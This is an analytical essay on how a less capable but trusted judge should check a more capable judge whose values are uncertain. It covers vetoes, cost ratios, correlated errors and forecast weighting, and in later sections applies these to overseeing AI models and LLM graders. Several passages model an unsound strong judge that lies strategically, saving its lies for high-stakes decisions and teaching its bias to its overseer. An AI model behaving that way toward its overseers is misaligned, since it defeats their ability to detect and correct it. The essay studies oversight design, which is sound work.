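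A weak judge's accuracy can vary in the same way around its average. Suppose it is right 94% of the time in one-fifth of cases and 64% of the time in the rest, for an average of 70%. If it can tell the two kinds of case apart, its answer should decide disagreements in the first kind, where its accuracy exceeds the capable judge's .892. This raises overall accuracy from .892 to .902. The gain is small because the judges disagree in only 15.5% of the cases where the weak judge is 94% accurate, though it is right in about two-thirds of those disagreements.

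The strong judge can state its confidence too, and we then have to discount it for trust. Let s be the stated confidence, and assume that a sound judge is right a share s of the time when it says s. Assume also that an unsound judge imitates a sound one: it names the wrong option, with the confidence that it really has in the other. The strong judge's answer is then right with probability

d = t·s + (1 − t)(1 − s)

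This is the formula for effective accuracy with stated confidence in place of skill, so the same limit applies. If trust, t, is at least .5, the discounted confidence, d, cannot exceed t, whatever confidence the strong judge states.

| Confidence the strong judge states | After discounting, with t = .90 |
|---|---|
| .60 | .58 |
| .75 | .70 |
| .90 | .82 |
| .99 | .892 |
| .999 | .899 |
| 1 | .90 |

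The weak judge should prevail whenever its confidence is higher than d. If the strong judge claims to be less than 75% sure, 70% confidence from the weak judge is enough. If the weak judge is more than 90% sure, it should prevail whatever the strong judge claims. For example, an outside director who has seen forged invoices and is 92% sure that a purchase would be a mistake shouldn't give way to a chief executive who claims to be 99.99% sure that it wouldn't be.

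If an unsound judge answers at random instead, the cap is .95, as it was for effective accuracy. An unsound judge is harder to detect if it imitates a sound judge's usual confidence than if it claims near-certainty every time. If a sound judge is near-certain in only one case out of ten and an unsound judge always claims to be, the chance that a near-certain statement comes from a sound judge falls from 90% to 47%.

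The weak judge's stated confidence must also match how often it is right. Dietrich calls this condition calibration and lists ways it can fail: the judge may toss a coin, lie, or be sincere but bad at judging probabilities. Of these, sound values rule out only lying. If the weak judge is right 80% of the time when it claims 94%, letting it prevail in those cases lowers overall accuracy from .892 to .874.

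Dietrich also works out how to combine some members' votes with other members' stated probabilities, and suggests asking the experts for the probabilities, since probabilities carry more information than votes. When the expert is the judge we distrust, there is some reason to ask the weak judge for a probability and the strong judge only for a vote. The strong judge is usually close to certain, and in the table, raising its stated confidence from .99 to 1 adds less than one percentage point after discounting. The weak judge's confidence varies more, and we have less reason to think it is faking that confidence.

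### When one mistake is worse than the other

Now suppose that the decision is whether to approve a proposal, and that approving a bad one does more harm than approving a good one does good. We measure both against what would happen if the proposal were rejected. If P is the probability that the proposal is good, approving it is worthwhile when

P × gain > (1 − P) × loss

If we divide both sides by (1 − P) and by the gain, one side becomes the odds that the proposal is good and the other becomes the cost ratio, which is the loss divided by the gain. So we should approve only if the combined odds exceed the cost ratio. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) established the general rule for committees of any size. The rule covers judges who are better at recognising one option than the other, and options that weren't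 equally likely to begin with.

Two judges can produce four combinations of votes. The weak judge's vote multiplies or divides the odds by 2.33 (.70/.30), and the strong judge's by 8.26 (.892/.108).

| Strong judge | Weak judge | Odds that the proposal is good | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | 19.3 | .95 |
| Approves | Rejects | 3.54 | .78 |
| Rejects | Approves | .28 | .22 |
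| Rejects | Rejects | .05 | .05 |

The best rule follows from comparing the cost ratio with the odds in this table.

- If the cost ratio is between .28 and 3.54, the strong judge should decide alone. Its approval is good enough even when the weak judge objects.
- If it is between 3.54 and 19.3, both judges must approve, so each has a veto.
- If it is above 19.3, nothing should be approved, because even two approvals leave too much doubt.

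At cost ratios below .28, where wrongly rejecting a proposal is the worse mistake, approval from either judge is enough. Below .05, every proposal should be approved.

In general, the range in which both must approve runs from the strong judge's odds divided by the weak judge's odds to the product of the two. The top of the range is therefore the bottom multiplied by the square of the weak judge's odds, which is about 5.4 here. If the weak judge does no better than a coin flip, its odds are 1 and the range disappears. Errors that the two judges share narrow the range from both ends. More skill in the strong judge moves it upwards, but not far while trust stays at .90.

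Inside this range, a proposal passes only if both judges approve it, so they have equal power even though their weights are .85 and 2.11. As the cost ratio passes 3.54, the weak judge goes from having no power to having as much as the strong one.

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared two ways of organising a pair of equally skilled reviewers. In what they call a hierarchy, both reviewers must approve a project, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. The hierarchy turns down more good projects, and the polyarchy accepts more bad ones. They found that the hierarchy does better exactly when a project that only one reviewer approves isn't worth taking.

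If their reviewers are equally good at spotting good and bad projects, a split decision doesn't change the odds that a project is good. When half the projects are good, the hierarchy is therefore better once the cost ratio is above 1. Our judges aren't equally accurate, so when they split and the strong judge approves, the odds are still 3.54 to 1 in the proposal's favour. This is why the strong judge should decide alone over a range of cost ratios.

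The next table compares letting the strong judge decide alone with requiring both judges to approve. It shows the average result for 100 proposals, half of them good. Approving a good proposal adds 1 to the score, and rejecting everything scores 0.

| Cost ratio | Strong judge alone | Both must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.8 | 28.0 |
| 5 | 17.6 | 23.1 |
| 10 | −9.4 | 15.0 |
| 15 | −36.4 | 6.9 |
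| 25 | −90.4 | −9.3 |

At a cost ratio of 10, the strong judge alone would do worse than rejecting every proposal, and the weak judge alone would do much worse still. The two judges together do better than rejecting every proposal.

Most of the benefit comes from the one case in ten in which the strong judge's values are unsound. At a cost ratio of 10, the weak judge's veto loses about 11 units per 100 proposals if the strong judge is sound and saves about 346 if it is unsound. With the veto, an unsound strong judge still leads to a loss of 148 units, because a weak judge that is right 70% of the time lets through 30% of the bad proposals it sees.

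Giving the weak judge a veto makes sense at ordinary ratios of harm to benefit only because we distrust the strong judge. If we trusted the strong judge completely, a wrong approval would have to do more than 42 times as much harm as a right one does good before we should give the weak judge a veto. The range of ratios in which the weak judge can change the decision also depends on how an unsound judge would behave.

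| Strong judge | Both must approve from | Nothing approved above |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trusted | 42.4 | 231 |
| Answers at random when unsound | 6.8 | 37.2 |
| Always approves when unsound | 3.9 | 21.2 |
| Always lies when unsound | 3.5 | 19.3 |

The executive who recommends every purchase is almost as worrying here as the systematic liar. Their rejections differ a great deal in credibility, but only the credibility of their approvals matters for the veto.

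A low base rate has the same effect as a high cost ratio. If only one proposal in ten is good, the odds start at 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, and every threshold falls by a factor of nine. A proposal then needs approval from both judges when the cost ratio is between about .39 and 2.1. This range includes 1, so the weak judge should have a veto even if both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

Dietrich's version of the rule shows that base rates need more care when judges state probabilities, because each judge has already taken the base rate into account. Suppose one proposal in ten is good, and two honest, independent judges study the same proposal and each give it a 50% chance of being good. Each judge has found evidence that multiplies the odds by nine. Together, the two pieces of evidence multiply the odds by 81, from 1:9 to 9:1, so the proposal has a 90% chance of being good.

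Stated confidence also lets the veto take effect more gradually as the cost ratio rises. Suppose again that half of the proposals are good, and that the strong judge has approved one. The weak judge should let it pass if its own probability that the proposal is good is above c/(c + 8.26), where c is the cost ratio. At a cost ratio of 3 this threshold is .27, so the weak judge should block the proposal only if it is more than 73% sure that the proposal is bad. The threshold rises to .55 at a cost ratio of 10 and .86 at 50. A weak judge that is sometimes very sure can therefore be useful at cost ratios where a plain yes or no would be useless.

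### The good proposals a veto blocks

Requiring both judges' approval means rejecting many good proposals. The strong judge alone approves 89% of them, but the two judges together approve only 62%. When the weak judge vetoes a proposal the strong judge approved, the veto is a mistake 78% of the time.

This could make the veto hard to defend. A board that blocked nine of its chief executive's proposed purchases, and later learned that seven would have made money, might conclude that it should stop interfering. At a cost ratio of 10, the board would be wrong, since the two bad purchases would have lost 20 units and the seven good ones would have gained 7. The number of mistaken vetoes isn't a good test unless we also know what each mistake cost.

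The weak judge can also do harm by using a veto when it shouldn't. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich explain that a rational committee member should vote as if that vote will decide the matter, because otherwise the vote makes no difference. A weak judge with a veto decides the matter only if the strong judge has approved. At a cost ratio of 2, a proposal that the strong judge likes and the weak judge dislikes is still worth approving, because the odds in its favor are 3.54 to 1. A weak judge that follows this reasoning will approve every proposal the strong judge approves, even those it dislikes.

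Outside directors who never block anything may therefore be behaving sensibly, though inattentive directors would have the same record. A veto does no harm if its holder knows when not to use it. But if the weak judge simply votes on its own impression, we should give it a veto only where the cost ratio justifies one.

Sah and Stiglitz suggest recovering some of the good proposals by giving rejected ones a second route to approval. Two separate pairs, each with a weak judge and a strong one, would approve 86% of good proposals and 6.4% of bad ones if approval by either pair were enough. The strong judge alone approves 89% and 10.8%, so the two pairs would approve slightly fewer good proposals and about 40% fewer bad ones. These figures assume that whether one strong judge is unsound is independent of whether the other is. More reviewers also cost more, which Sah and Stiglitz see as the real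 limit on how accurate an organisation can be.

The veto takes fairly little work, because the weak judge needs to review only the proposals that the strong judge has approved, which are half of all proposals in the running example. But it has to review those properly because, as Sah and Stiglitz observe, a right to intervene creates a need to gather the information that would justify intervening.

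### When rejection isn't safe

A veto protects people only if rejecting a proposal leaves them reasonably safe. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich describe a panel of doctors deciding on a risky operation. The patient will recover completely if it succeeds but may die if it fails. If the panel rejects the operation, the patient will be left with a serious disability.

Suppose we value full recovery at 1, death at 0 and life with the disability at .6. A successful operation gains .4 and a fatal one loses .6, so the loss is 1.5 times the gain and the strong judge should decide alone. If the untreated condition were mild, with a value of .9, an equally dangerous operation could gain only .1 and could lose .9. The loss would then be 9 times the gain, and both judges should have to approve.

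We therefore need to consider the harm from a wrong rejection as well as from a wrong approval. A veto can seem prudent when we look only at the risks of acting, but it can be reckless if doing nothing is also dangerous. If a wrong rejection would be much worse than a wrong approval, one judge's approval should be enough.

An unsound strong judge can also exploit the default, since its veto lets it block almost every good proposal. If rejection is safe, we only miss the gains from those proposals. But if rejection is harmful, the strong judge can do damage by blocking them, and the weak judge's veto cannot prevent it.

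### Trust that depends on the stakes

The calculation also assumes that trust is the same for every decision. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who has to decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. That person can earn a reputation by being reliable, and in some situations can benefit from exploiting it. Morris (1997) describes how, in Sobel's model and a later one by Benabou and Laroque (1992), a bad adviser sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

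If being caught in a lie damages an adviser's reputation about equally whatever the lie was about, a bad adviser should save its lies for the decisions where lying gains it the most. It would be honest about small matters for years, so we could learn about its skill from a long record of good advice on them, but almost nothing about its values.

A sound adviser's behaviour can also change with the stakes. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows that an adviser who shares the decision maker's aims may still lie to avoid looking biased. In the earlier draft, Morris finds that such an adviser can be fully honest when the current decision is important enough, but conveys no information when the decision matters too little compared with the adviser's reputation. So a sound adviser may be least informative on small matters, where a bad one has reason to be honest.

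Decisions of very different sizes can have the same cost ratio. Buying a company for a million dollars and buying one for a billion may both have a cost ratio of 10, because the possible gain and the possible loss grow in proportion. The best rule would treat the two purchases alike if trust were the same for both. But trust may be lower for the large purchase, because an executive who would never risk a career over the small one might do so over the large one.

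Suppose .90 is an average over decisions of every size, and the right figure for the largest purchases is .80. The strong judge's effective accuracy on those purchases is then .794, and both judges must approve when the cost ratio is between about 1.7 and 9.0. At a cost ratio of 10, a board using the average figure would buy whenever both judges approve, when it should not buy at all. On small purchases, where even an unsound executive has reason to be honest, trust may be close to 1. The range then starts at about 42, so at a cost ratio of 10 the executive should decide alone.

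## Errors the two judges share

An executive who wants to buy a rival firm usually prepares the papers that the directors read before voting. If the executive overlooks a lawsuit against the rival, the papers won't mention it, and the directors will probably overlook it too. The directors therefore tend to make mistakes on the same purchases as the executive. The veto thresholds calculated so far rest on the assumption that the two judges' mistakes are independent, so they overstate how useful the weak judge's check would be here.

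### What agreement is worth

To measure the overlap, give each judge a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one. The error correlation, ρ, is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two lists. It is 0 when the mistakes are independent and positive when they coincide more often than chance would produce. The probability that both judges are wrong is

(1 − p_W)(1 − e) + ρ √( p_W(1 − p_W) · e(1 − e) )

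In the running example, the probability that both judges are wrong is .0324 + .142ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The other three probabilities follow from the judges' accuracies, which stay at 70% for the weak judge and 89.2% for the strong one. The last two columns give the odds that a proposal is good, assuming that half of all proposals are good and that the judges' errors overlap equally on good and bad ones.

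| Error correlation | Both right | Only strong right | Only weak right | Both wrong | Odds if both approve | Odds if only strong approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .624 | .268 | .076 | .032 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| .21 | .654 | .238 | .046 | .062 | 10.5 | 5.2 |
| .35 | .674 | .218 | .026 | .082 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| .53 | .700 | .192 | 0 | .108 | 6.5 | no limit |

When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the strong judge should still decide every disagreement, as with independent errors. Correlation reduces the two columns in which only one judge is right by the same amount, so the difference between them is .192 in every row.

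Agreement between the judges is weaker evidence when their mistakes are correlated. Two approvals put the odds that a proposal is good at 19.3 to 1 if the mistakes are independent, but at only 10.5 to 1 if their correlation is .21. The weak judge's objection is also weaker evidence, so a proposal that only the strong judge approves has odds of 5.2 to 1 instead of 3.5 to 1. The range of cost ratios in which both judges should have to approve therefore shrinks from 3.5–19.3 to 5.2–10.5. At a cost ratio of 10, requiring both approvals earns 1.6 units per 100 proposals, compared with 15.0 when the mistakes are independent.

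As the two judges' mistakes become more correlated, the veto loses its value because the weak judge catches fewer of the strong judge's mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, the weak judge objects to 70% of the bad proposals that the strong judge approves. This falls to 42% at a correlation of .21 and to about 24% at .35.

At a correlation of .35, the range closes. A weak judge could reach that correlation by adopting the strong judge's answer in 51% of cases and tossing a coin in the rest. It would still be right 70% of the time, the same record as an independent judge with a skill of .70, but its vote would add no information to the strong judge's. So before using a weak judge as a check on the strong one, we need to know where its right answers come from as well as how often it is right.

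When the correlation between the two judges' errors is above .35, an objection from the weak judge becomes a reason to approve. At .53, the highest correlation these two accuracies allow, the weak judge makes every mistake the strong judge makes and some others, so whenever the two disagree, the weak judge is wrong.

Shapley and Grofman give another example in which agreement is a bad sign. One of three voters is sure to be wrong, but nobody knows which one. Suppose the other two are each right 90% of the time, independently. If all three agree, they must all be wrong. Following the majority gives the right answer 81% of the time, and following it on split votes but opposing it on unanimous ones raises that to 82%. The cause is different here, because the voters' errors are negatively correlated, but we still can't tell what agreement is worth without knowing how the errors are related.

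### Combining numerical estimates

A yes-or-no vote gives the weak judge either a veto or no power. If the judges estimate a quantity, such as a rival firm's value, giving the weak judge any weight above zero moves the answer.

The standard formula for these weights comes from Bates and Granger (1969). Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, credits them and Reid, who published at about the same time, with the first general model for combining forecasts optimally. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, give the two-forecast version.

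Suppose neither judge's estimates are too high or too low on average. The standard deviations of their errors are σ_W and σ_S, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. If the weak judge gets a weight of w and the strong judge gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

w²σ_W² + (1 − w)²σ_S² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Wσ_S

The best w makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to w equal to zero and solving gives

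w = (σ_S² − ρσ_Wσ_S) / (σ_W² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Wσ_S)

Suppose the weak judge's valuations are typically off by $10 million and the strong judge's by $2 million. If their errors are independent, the weak judge's weight is 4/(100 + 4), or about 4%.

To model distrust, suppose the strong judge's estimates also contain a bias that is the same in every case. An executive may push valuations up to win approval for a purchase, or down to block one. If we expect a push in a particular direction, we should first subtract its expected size. Given what we know, the remaining bias has a mean of zero and a variance of τ².

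Because we don't know the bias, it works like extra error. The strong judge's total error variance becomes σ_S² + τ², and the weak judge's weight, with independent errors, becomes

w = (σ_S² + τ²) / (σ_W² + σ_S² + τ²)

If the bias is typically about $5 million in either direction, the weak judge's weight rises from 4% to 29/129, or 22%. The combined estimate then has a root mean square error of $4.7 million, compared with $5.4 million for the strong judge alone and $10 million for the weak judge alone. So the weak judge improves the result without a veto, even though its own estimates are much worse.

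### Negative weights

The formula gives the weak judge a negative weight when ρ is greater than σ_S/σ_W, which is .2 in the example if the strong judge has no bias. At a correlation of .5, the weak judge's weight is −6/84, or about −.07. If the strong judge then values the firm at $100 million and the weak judge at $110 million, the best estimate is $99.3 million, which is lower than both valuations.

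This is easier to see if the correlation is 1, so that the weak judge's error is always five times the strong judge's. If the firm is really worth $100 million and the strong judge says $102 million, the weak judge will say $110 million. From the $8 million gap, we can work out that both estimates are too high and by how much. A weight of −.25 on the weak judge moves the answer from $102 million to exactly $100 million. As Radchenko and colleagues explain, a negative weight is useful because it lets the combined forecast fall outside the range of the original forecasts when both are too high or both too low.

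The use of negative weights in practice is disputed. Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, write that weighted averages that try to account for accuracy and dependence tend to perform poorly, and that an important reason is that the estimated weights are unstable. If two forecasters have typical errors of 9 and 10 and a correlation of .95, the formula gives the more precise one a weight of 1.45 and the other −.45. If a short record leads us to mix up which is more precise, we give each forecaster the other's weight.

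Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, offer a theoretical explanation for why estimated weights perform poorly. As Radchenko and colleagues describe it, the usual theory treats the weights as fixed numbers, but estimating them adds error to the combined forecast. That error can exceed the gain from better weights.

Forecasters usually deal with the problem by setting negative weights to zero, which Radchenko and colleagues call trimming. They agree that trimming often helps because it makes the weights less erratic, though it also biases them somewhat. But they consider zero an arbitrary limit and propose using past data to set the lowest permitted weight. They tested this on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters and found that in many cases the best limit was not zero. Compared with a simple average, their method improved forecasts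 by more than 10% for inflation, up to 20% for economic growth and more than 20% for unemployment.

Instability is less of a problem when one judge is far more precise than the other. In the valuation example, raising the correlation from .4 to .6 only moves the weak judge's weight from −.05 to −.10. Allowing a negative weight also helps only slightly, reducing the typical error from $2 million to about $1.9 million at a correlation of .5.

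We have a stronger reason for caution if we doubt the strong judge's values. A weight of −.07 on the weak judge means a weight of 1.07 on the strong one, which slightly enlarges any bias in the strong judge's estimates. If the formula includes a bias that is typically $5 million, and the random parts of the two judges' errors have a correlation of .5, the weak judge's weight is about .17. With a bias of that size, no correlation between the random parts could make the weight negative, as long as the weak judge doesn't share the bias.

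### A weak judge that has learned from the strong one

Weak judges often do share the bias. A minister may teach the ruler how to read the public accounts, and directors may learn the industry from the executive they supervise. Suppose the weak judge's estimates absorb a share κ of the strong judge's bias. At κ = 0 the weak judge is free of the bias, and at κ = 1 it has taken over all of it. If B is the bias, the two estimates are

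strong estimate = true value + B + the strong judge's random error

weak estimate = true value + κB + the weak judge's random error

With independent random errors, the Bates–Granger formula becomes

w = (σ_S² + (1 − κ)τ²) / (σ_W² + σ_S² + (1 − κ)²τ²)

The next table again uses typical random errors of $10 million and $2 million, and a typical bias of $5 million.

| Share of bias absorbed (κ) | Weak judge's best weight | Share of bias left in the combined estimate | Typical combined error ($ million) |
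|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .22 | .78 | 4.7 |
| .5 | .15 | .93 | 5.2 |
| .8 | .09 | .98 | 5.3 |
| 1 | .04 | 1 | 5.4 |

At κ = 1, every possible weighting contains the full bias, so the choice of weights can't reduce it. The bias therefore drops out of the formula, and the weak judge's weight returns to 4%, the same as if we trusted the strong judge completely.

If the weak judge exaggerates its teacher's views, κ is greater than 1. In this example, the weak judge's weight turns negative once κ passes 1.16, because the gap between its views and its teacher's then shows which way the teacher leans.

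Learning from the strong judge can also make the weak judge more accurate, which hides the damage. Suppose the lessons cut the weak judge's random error from $10 million to $4 million but pass on all of the strong judge's bias. The weak judge's estimates then typically miss by $6.4 million instead of $10 million, so anyone who tests it alone will think the lessons worked. But the best combination of the two judges now misses by $5.3 million, up from $4.7 million before the lessons, so the untaught weak judge is the better check on the strong one.

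The lessons also make the bias harder to detect. If we subtract the weak judge's estimate from the strong judge's, the true value cancels, leaving (1 − κ)B plus the two judges' random errors. Averaged over 100 valuations, the random part of this gap is typically about $1 million. A bias of $5 million would stand out at κ = 0. At κ = .8 the average gap would be only $1 million, and we would need 2,500 valuations to see the bias as clearly. At κ = 1 no number of comparisons would reveal it, and we might be reassured by how closely the two judges agree.

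Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general result about errors shared by AI models that score other models' answers. Suppose some answers are better than we thought, but every judge underrates them by the same amount. Each judge would give the same scores if the answers were no better than we thought and the judges had made no such error. We can't tell these two situations apart from the scores or from the disagreements between judges. To do that, we need an outside measure of quality or an extra assumption about how the errors arise.

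For a purchase, an outside measure could be the price the firm later sells for, or a valuation by someone the executive never taught. Afrin and Shihab warn that an imperfect outside measure's own errors look exactly like an error that all the judges share. They show that two outside measures can distinguish the two kinds of error if the measures' errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors.

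### Many strong judges with the same values

If one strong judge might be biased, consulting several helps when their values are independent. It hardly helps when they are copies of one system, or executives who all serve the same hidden owner, because then either all of them are biased or none is.

Suppose a panel of strong judges decides by majority, and M is the probability that a majority of them finds the right answer. If unsound judges all report the opposite of what they find, the panel's accuracy follows the formula for effective accuracy, with M in place of skill:

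tM + (1 − t)(1 − M)

More judges bring M closer to 1, but the panel's accuracy still can't exceed t, the same limit that applies to a single judge. In the running example, one strong judge is right with probability .892 and three are right with probability .8998, while an unlimited number would reach .90. Extra judges remove only honest mistakes, which account for .008 of the single judge's .108 error rate.

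Someone who treats the copies as independent will be badly overconfident. After three approvals, they would put the odds that a proposal is good at about 563 to 1 (8.26 × 8.26 × 8.26), when the true odds are about 9 to 1. The errors of any two copies have a correlation of about .90, even though their honest mistakes are independent.

The limit of t applies to judges that coordinate their lies. If unsound copies answered at random and independently, they would agree only half the time, while sound copies would agree 98% of the time, so comparing the answers of several copies would be a good way to test whether they were sound.

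Shapley and Grofman suggest how to weight voters who come in groups like this. They divide the voters into blocs, so that errors may be correlated within a bloc but not between blocs. Each bloc decides by whatever rule works best inside it, then counts as a single voter weighted by the log-odds that its decision is right. They add that this is still a very good approximation if correlations between blocs are small.

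Under this method, the combined weight of the strong judge's copies can never exceed 2.20, the log-odds of .90. Three independent weak judges weigh 2.54 together, so if all three agree, they should outvote any number of copies. If we counted the copies separately, three of them would weigh 6.33, and it would take eight weak judges to outvote them.

How voters are grouped can matter even when they all look equally good. Shapley and Grofman divide nine voters into three districts of three. As in their three-voter example, one voter in each district is sure to be wrong. If the other two are each right 90% of the time, a simple majority of all nine is right 88.6% of the time. Letting each district vote and following the majority of districts raises this to 90.5%.

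A weak judge that has learned everything from the strong judge belongs in the strong judge's bloc. If they are the only judges, there is only one bloc and no independent check, however many votes each has.

For numerical estimates, the loss from shared errors has a simple measure. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. If n judges are equally precise and every pair has the same error correlation, averaging their estimates is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

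n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of .90, a thousand judges are worth about 1.1 independent ones.

Averaging also doesn't remove errors the judges share, so anyone who searches for those errors can exploit them. Afrin and Shihab study a system that generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from the judges. If large errors are about as rare as in a bell curve, the average score can overstate the chosen answer's quality by up to √(2 ln K) times the typical error in that average, plus any constant offset. Before any offset, the limit is about 2.1 times the typical error for 10 answers and 3.0 times for 100.

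### Shared mistakes among language models

Much of the recent evidence on shared errors comes from large language models, because thousands of them can answer the same questions. Developers use these models to grade other models' answers, and sometimes have several vote in the hope that they make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On Helm, a Stanford benchmark with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Errors were also highly correlated when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

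Part of this overlap may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. A plausible wrong answer would attract even models that had nothing in common. But a shared mistake is equally harmful to anyone relying on a second model as a check, whatever caused it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how shared errors affect a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 questions, the right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average error correlation was .391, so by the formula above, the nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right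 about 94% of the time.

All nine judges agreed on 319 questions, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Ambiguous questions don't explain most of this overlap, because on the 179 questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Some of the shared errors may still be on questions with no clear answer, where the models gave a reasonable answer that most people didn't give.

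Kohli found that weighting each judge by its accuracy on other questions barely helped, with the panel right 72.2% of the time. A standard method that estimates each judge's error rates without seeing the right answers was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to .456.

Models' mistakes seem to become more alike as the models improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model with others in its group from different developers, using a measure that is zero when two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. Question difficulty had only a slight effect on similarity,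 so it doesn't appear to explain the trend.

More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs from a benchmark called RewardBench. Five small models that anyone can download had an average error correlation of .20 and were right 66% of the time on average. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, had an average error correlation of .56 and were right 92% of the time on average.

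Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the correlation between the models' errors. When the key is wrong and two accurate models both choose the better answer, both are marked wrong. If two models were each marked wrong 8% of the time and 4% of the key was wrong, their measured error correlation would be about .43 even if their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting up to 10% of the key hardly changed the correlation, but they tested this on the less accurate models, for which a faulty key matters much less. On a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the three leading models were right only 71% of the time and their correlation was .60. A few errors in the key couldn't produce a correlation that high at that accuracy, but a key that consistently differed from the models' own standards could.

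Using models from different companies reduces shared errors only a little. On the Helm questions, Kim and colleagues found that two models shared a wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often when they came from the same company, and about 13 points more often when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared company added about 7 points, a shared underlying design about 8, and higher accuracy in both models 5.

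Kohli found an average correlation of about .44 between judges from the same family and .39 between judges from different families, and the three most similar pairs were all from different families. Among leading models on RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of .42 between models from different companies and .40 between different versions of Google's Gemini.

Pairing models of very different ability makes a bigger difference. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only .07 between a leading model and a small one. This is partly because a judge that is rarely wrong can't share many of the mistakes of one that is often wrong. With average accuracies like those of the two models, the correlation couldn't exceed about .49. But .07 is low even against that limit, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a weak judge to check a strong one. In the running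 example, a correlation of .07 would leave the weak judge with a useful veto at cost ratios between 3.9 and 15.0.

Adding the five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to, from 1.9 to 3.8. But on RewardBench, a simple majority of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. On PKU-SafeRLHF the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Independent errors therefore help, but they don't always make up for lower skill when every judge has one vote.

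A strong model trained on a weaker model's answers also improved more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. Goel and colleagues studied 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks and found a correlation of −.85 between initial similarity and improvement, or −.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. This doesn't prove that similarity was the cause, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

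Shared mistakes distort grading as well. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others and found that graders gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after controlling for accuracy. In one case, a grader marked a smaller model from its own family as 71% correct and a more accurate model from another company as 67% correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrate weaker models, because they accept any wrong answer they would also have given. They underrate stronger models, because they reject right answers to questions that they themselves get wrong. A weak judge that uses its own answers to measure a strong judge's skill will therefore tend to underestimate that skill.

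These four studies compare models' answers with an answer key, and none tests what happens when a strong model lies. In the running example, lies cause most of the strong judge's errors. A weak judge that doesn't share a strong judge's honest mistakes may still believe its lies, especially if it relies on the strong judge for its information. If the weak judge catches only about four in ten of the strong judge's wrong reports, the error correlation returns to .21.

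## How the best division changes as the capability gap widens

The running example fixes the strong judge's skill at .99 and the weak judge's at .70. In practice, the gap may keep growing, because an executive learns more about the business every year than part-time directors can, and AI models improve faster than the people who oversee them. A wide enough gap makes the weak judge useless as a check if we trust the strong judge completely. Without complete trust, the weak judge can keep a role however wide the gap becomes, though the size of that role depends on how trust changes as skill rises.

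### More skill at the same level of trust

In the next table, trust stays at .90 and the weak judge's skill at .70 while the strong judge's skill rises from .70 to 1. As before, an unsound strong judge always lies and the judges' errors are independent. The two middle columns give the range of cost ratios in which approval should require both judges. The last column gives the level of trust at which following the strong judge is as accurate as following the weak one.

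| Strong judge's skill | Effective accuracy | Weight | Both must approve, trust .90 | Both must approve, full trust | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .70 | .66 | .66 | 1.2–4.5 | 1.0–5.4 | 1 |
| .80 | .74 | 1.05 | 1.2–6.6 | 1.7–9.3 | .833 |
| .90 | .82 | 1.52 | 2.0–10.6 | 3.9–21.0 | .75 |
| .99 | .892 | 2.11 | 3.5–19.3 | 42.4–231 | .704 |
| 1 | .90 | 2.20 | 3.9–21.0 | never | .70 |

In the first row, the judges are equally skilled but only one is certainly sound, so the weak judge's decision should prevail when they disagree. The strong judge overtakes the weak judge when its skill reaches .75, which gives it an effective accuracy of .70.

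If the strong judge is fully trusted, the veto range rises without limit as the judge's skill grows. Each tenfold cut in its error rate raises both ends about tenfold, so at a skill of .999 the range is roughly 430 to 2,330. With trust at .90, the range rises no further than 3.9 to 21.0, the same range as for a fully trusted judge with a skill of .90. If a wrong approval does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, a fully trusted judge no longer needs the weak judge's veto once its skill reaches about .96, but a judge with a trust of .90 needs it however skilled it becomes.

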